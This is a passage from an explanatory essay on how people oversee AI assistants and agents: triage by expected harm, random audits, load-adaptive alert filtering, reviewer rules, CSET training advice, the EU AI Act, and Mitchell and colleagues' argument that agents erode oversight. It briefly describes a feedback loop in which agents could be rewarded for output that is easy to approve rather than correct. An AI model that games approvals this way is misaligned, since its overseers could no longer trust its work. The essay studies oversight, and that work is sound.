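She should get cases 4 and 1, which account for 70 of the 83 points of expected harm. The machine is least certain about case 2, but a mistake there would do little harm. An assistant that selected the two least certain cases would send her cases 2 and 3, and she could prevent only 13 points of expected harm.

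This assumes that she always gets the answer right. If she would also be wrong 1% of the time on case 4, sending it to her would prevent no harm on average. It also assumes that every case takes equally long. Suppose case 4 takes an hour and each of the others takes five minutes. Reviewing case 4 then prevents less than one point of harm per minute, compared with four for case 1 and two for case 3. If she had only ten minutes, she should spend them on cases 1 and 3.

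Somebody, perhaps the supplier, also has to decide how much harm each mistake would do.

A more serious weakness is that the error estimates may be wrong. Suppose the machine is wrong in 40% of cases like case 3, rather than the estimated 10%. The expected harm is then 40, so case 3 should replace case 1. But the leader never sees case 3, so she can't discover that the estimate was too low. Small probabilities are especially hard to verify. If the true chance of error in case 4 were 0.1% rather than 1%, its expected harm would fall from 50 to 5, but nobody could tell the difference without the outcomes of many similar cases.

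Random checks of the suppressed cases can reveal such mistakes. Suppose the assistant keeps 1,000 cases a month from the leader and estimates that 1% of its answers are wrong. A deputy checks 50 of these cases at random. If the estimate is right, she will find no errors in about 60% of months. If the true rate is 10%, she will find about five errors in a typical month and almost always at least one. The checks have to be random because checking only the cases with high error estimates would miss those where the estimate is wrongly low.

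She will still find only about one in twenty of the hidden errors. The checks are useful mainly because they show whether the leader can rely on the estimates. Detecting rare disasters may require a separate, larger sample of the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Adjusting to the leader's load

An assistant with a fixed budget has the same limit on a quiet night as in an emergency. Adaptive assistants change how much they pass on as the person's load changes. Earlier designs estimated load from brain activity, heart rate or mistakes, but sensors are awkward to wear at work.

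In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) suggest estimating cognitive load from a person's surroundings. Their example is a submarine technician who tracks nearby vessels and monitors security alerts from a network of nearly a thousand devices. Many of the alerts are harmless, and some concern faults that the crew can't fix at sea. The design is untested, and the researchers call its central claim a hypothesis.

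The software would use data the submarine already records. It would rate load as high if, for example, the submarine was at periscope depth, was tracking more than 15 vessels or had manoeuvred at least three times in the past hour. It would separately estimate the network's exposure to attack, mainly from whether outside communications were active. The software would raise the threshold for showing minor alerts as load increased and lower it as exposure increased.

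For each alert, the software would then either handle it and keep a record, ask the technician to check the riskiest step in its reasoning, ask for a full review, or pass the alert to experts on shore, which requires a working connection.

A busy technician would see fewer alerts, which might happen just when an attack could do the most damage. Conklin and colleagues respond that workload and exposure to attack can vary separately. During a torpedo attack with no outside connection, workload is high but exposure is low, so the software could safely hold back minor alerts. During routine communications, it would show more of them. In the hardest case, when both are high, the decision depends on the importance of the alert and whether help is available, but the proposal gives no exact rule for weighing them.

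The estimate also reflects the submarine's situation better than the person's condition. On a quiet night, the software would rate someone's load as low even if they were exhausted at the end of a long watch. To limit the damage from wrong estimates, Conklin and colleagues require the software to save every alert it handles alone for a later audit and to have the technician regularly review a sample.

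An emergency department could use the same approach, estimating a lead doctor's load from the number of patients waiting. It would first need to test whether doctors miss more errors when that number is high. The submarine design also needs an equivalent test first.

### Rules for leaders and their staff

Some remedies need new software, while employers can introduce others without it. Links from a summary to its sources need software, but they work only if people use them. The manager in the earlier example spent three minutes comparing each summary with its report. If a link to the exact passage cut that to one minute, she could check ten summaries in 10 minutes instead of 30. But a link can't lead her to something the summary left out. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) also cite research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a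 sign of accuracy.

A second briefing is better at revealing omissions if whoever prepares it works from the original reports without seeing the first briefing. If a different AI model prepares the second briefing, it may still miss the same things as the first model. A deputy could compare the two briefings and give the leader only the differences. This would save the leader much of the reading, but the organisation would do the work twice. The extra work is easier to justify for a decision to restart a plant than for a weekly sales report.

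A limit on the number of agents per person protects the time available for review. In Long and colleagues' interviews, most developers ran two to four sessions at once, most commonly three. A limit based on review time would be more sensible than a fixed number, though employers that want more output may not welcome it. For example, a manager who can review for four hours a day and needs 20 minutes to check each result can check 12 results a day. If each agent produces three results a day, she should run four agents. If the agents become twice as fast, she should run two.

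Regular practice without the assistant may slow the loss of skill suspected in the colonoscopy study. Marot and colleagues included it in their 2020 proposal for grid operators, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend it for people who oversee AI agents. It may take less time than it seems. The manager in the earlier example saved 26 minutes a day with her assistant. If she read every report herself on one working day a month, or about one in 20, she would lose an average of 1.3 minutes of that saving a day. Checking five extra reports every day, at three minutes each, would use up more than half of it. Nobody seems to know how much practice a leader needs, and one day a month may be too little.

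Planted errors can show whether reviewers are still paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or get more training. The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives some support for this kind of feedback, since people fixed more hidden mistakes after seeing their earlier results. But somebody has to make sure nobody acts on a planted error. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well.

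For military commanders, the most detailed advice on training comes from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. It recommends that they:

- decide when, where and in what circumstances their forces may use an AI system
- train its operators thoroughly, with formal examinations for those involved in lethal operations
- have their units certified again at regular intervals
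- appoint an officer who is responsible for AI and records both system flaws and users' mistakes

Part of the training covers questions that AI can't settle. CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, which lack good models and data. A commander can reasonably rely more on software that calculates where a missile will land than on software that forecasts what an enemy general will do next. She also has to notice when a situation differs from the system's training data, which is hard if her staff show her only its conclusions.

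CSET addresses leaders directly, unlike most of the research on assistants, but its recommendations are based on analysis, not on a comparison of trained and untrained units. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, knowledge and experience of AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. Practice in finding errors in an assistant's output may therefore be more useful than general lessons about AI. Carrying out the recommendations would also take staff time, and the responsible officer would need enough authority to tell a commander to stop using a popular system.

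### The legal duty of oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will make human oversight of high-risk AI a legal duty. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, people who oversee such a system must be able to monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and override or disregard it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery. The Act exempts purely military systems, and an assistant that summarises a chief executive's email would not normally count as high-risk.

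Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can do what such rules expect of them. In their August 2026 position paper, they argue that current AI agents weaken the human oversight that these agents depend on. Agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, and keep asking for approval, so users begin to approve without paying close attention. Users also do less of the work themselves and lose the skills they need to judge it. Developers may then use the careless approvals as training data, which would reward agents for output that is easy to approve rather than correct.

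Good evidence supports the argument about attention, including the growth in approvals without comment at the software company that He and colleagues studied. The evidence for lost skill is weaker. Some of it comes from self-reports and from an early study of brain activity during essay writing, a task very different from supervising agents. The feedback loop is plausible, but the paper gives no measurements of it.

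Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that better tools will solve the problem. They partly agree, but reply that no interface can fix exhaustion from long sessions or a reviewer's lack of expertise. The evidence from ParallelPilot is consistent with both positions, since it made agents easier to track but did not make developers feel significantly more in control. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and its user has to follow the plan while the agent carries it out.

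They therefore recommend combining pauses, planted errors, breaks, rotation and separate reviewers, and say that no single measure is enough. They have not tested the combination, and its total cost could be high. Adding all of these measures without reducing the number of agents could leave a supervisor with more work than before. Mitchell and colleagues also say that staff who benefit from an agent's output should not approve it, and that employers should drop productivity targets that discourage careful review. A manager whose bonus depends on how many tasks her agents finish has a reason to approve their work quickly, even if she has the legal power to stop them.
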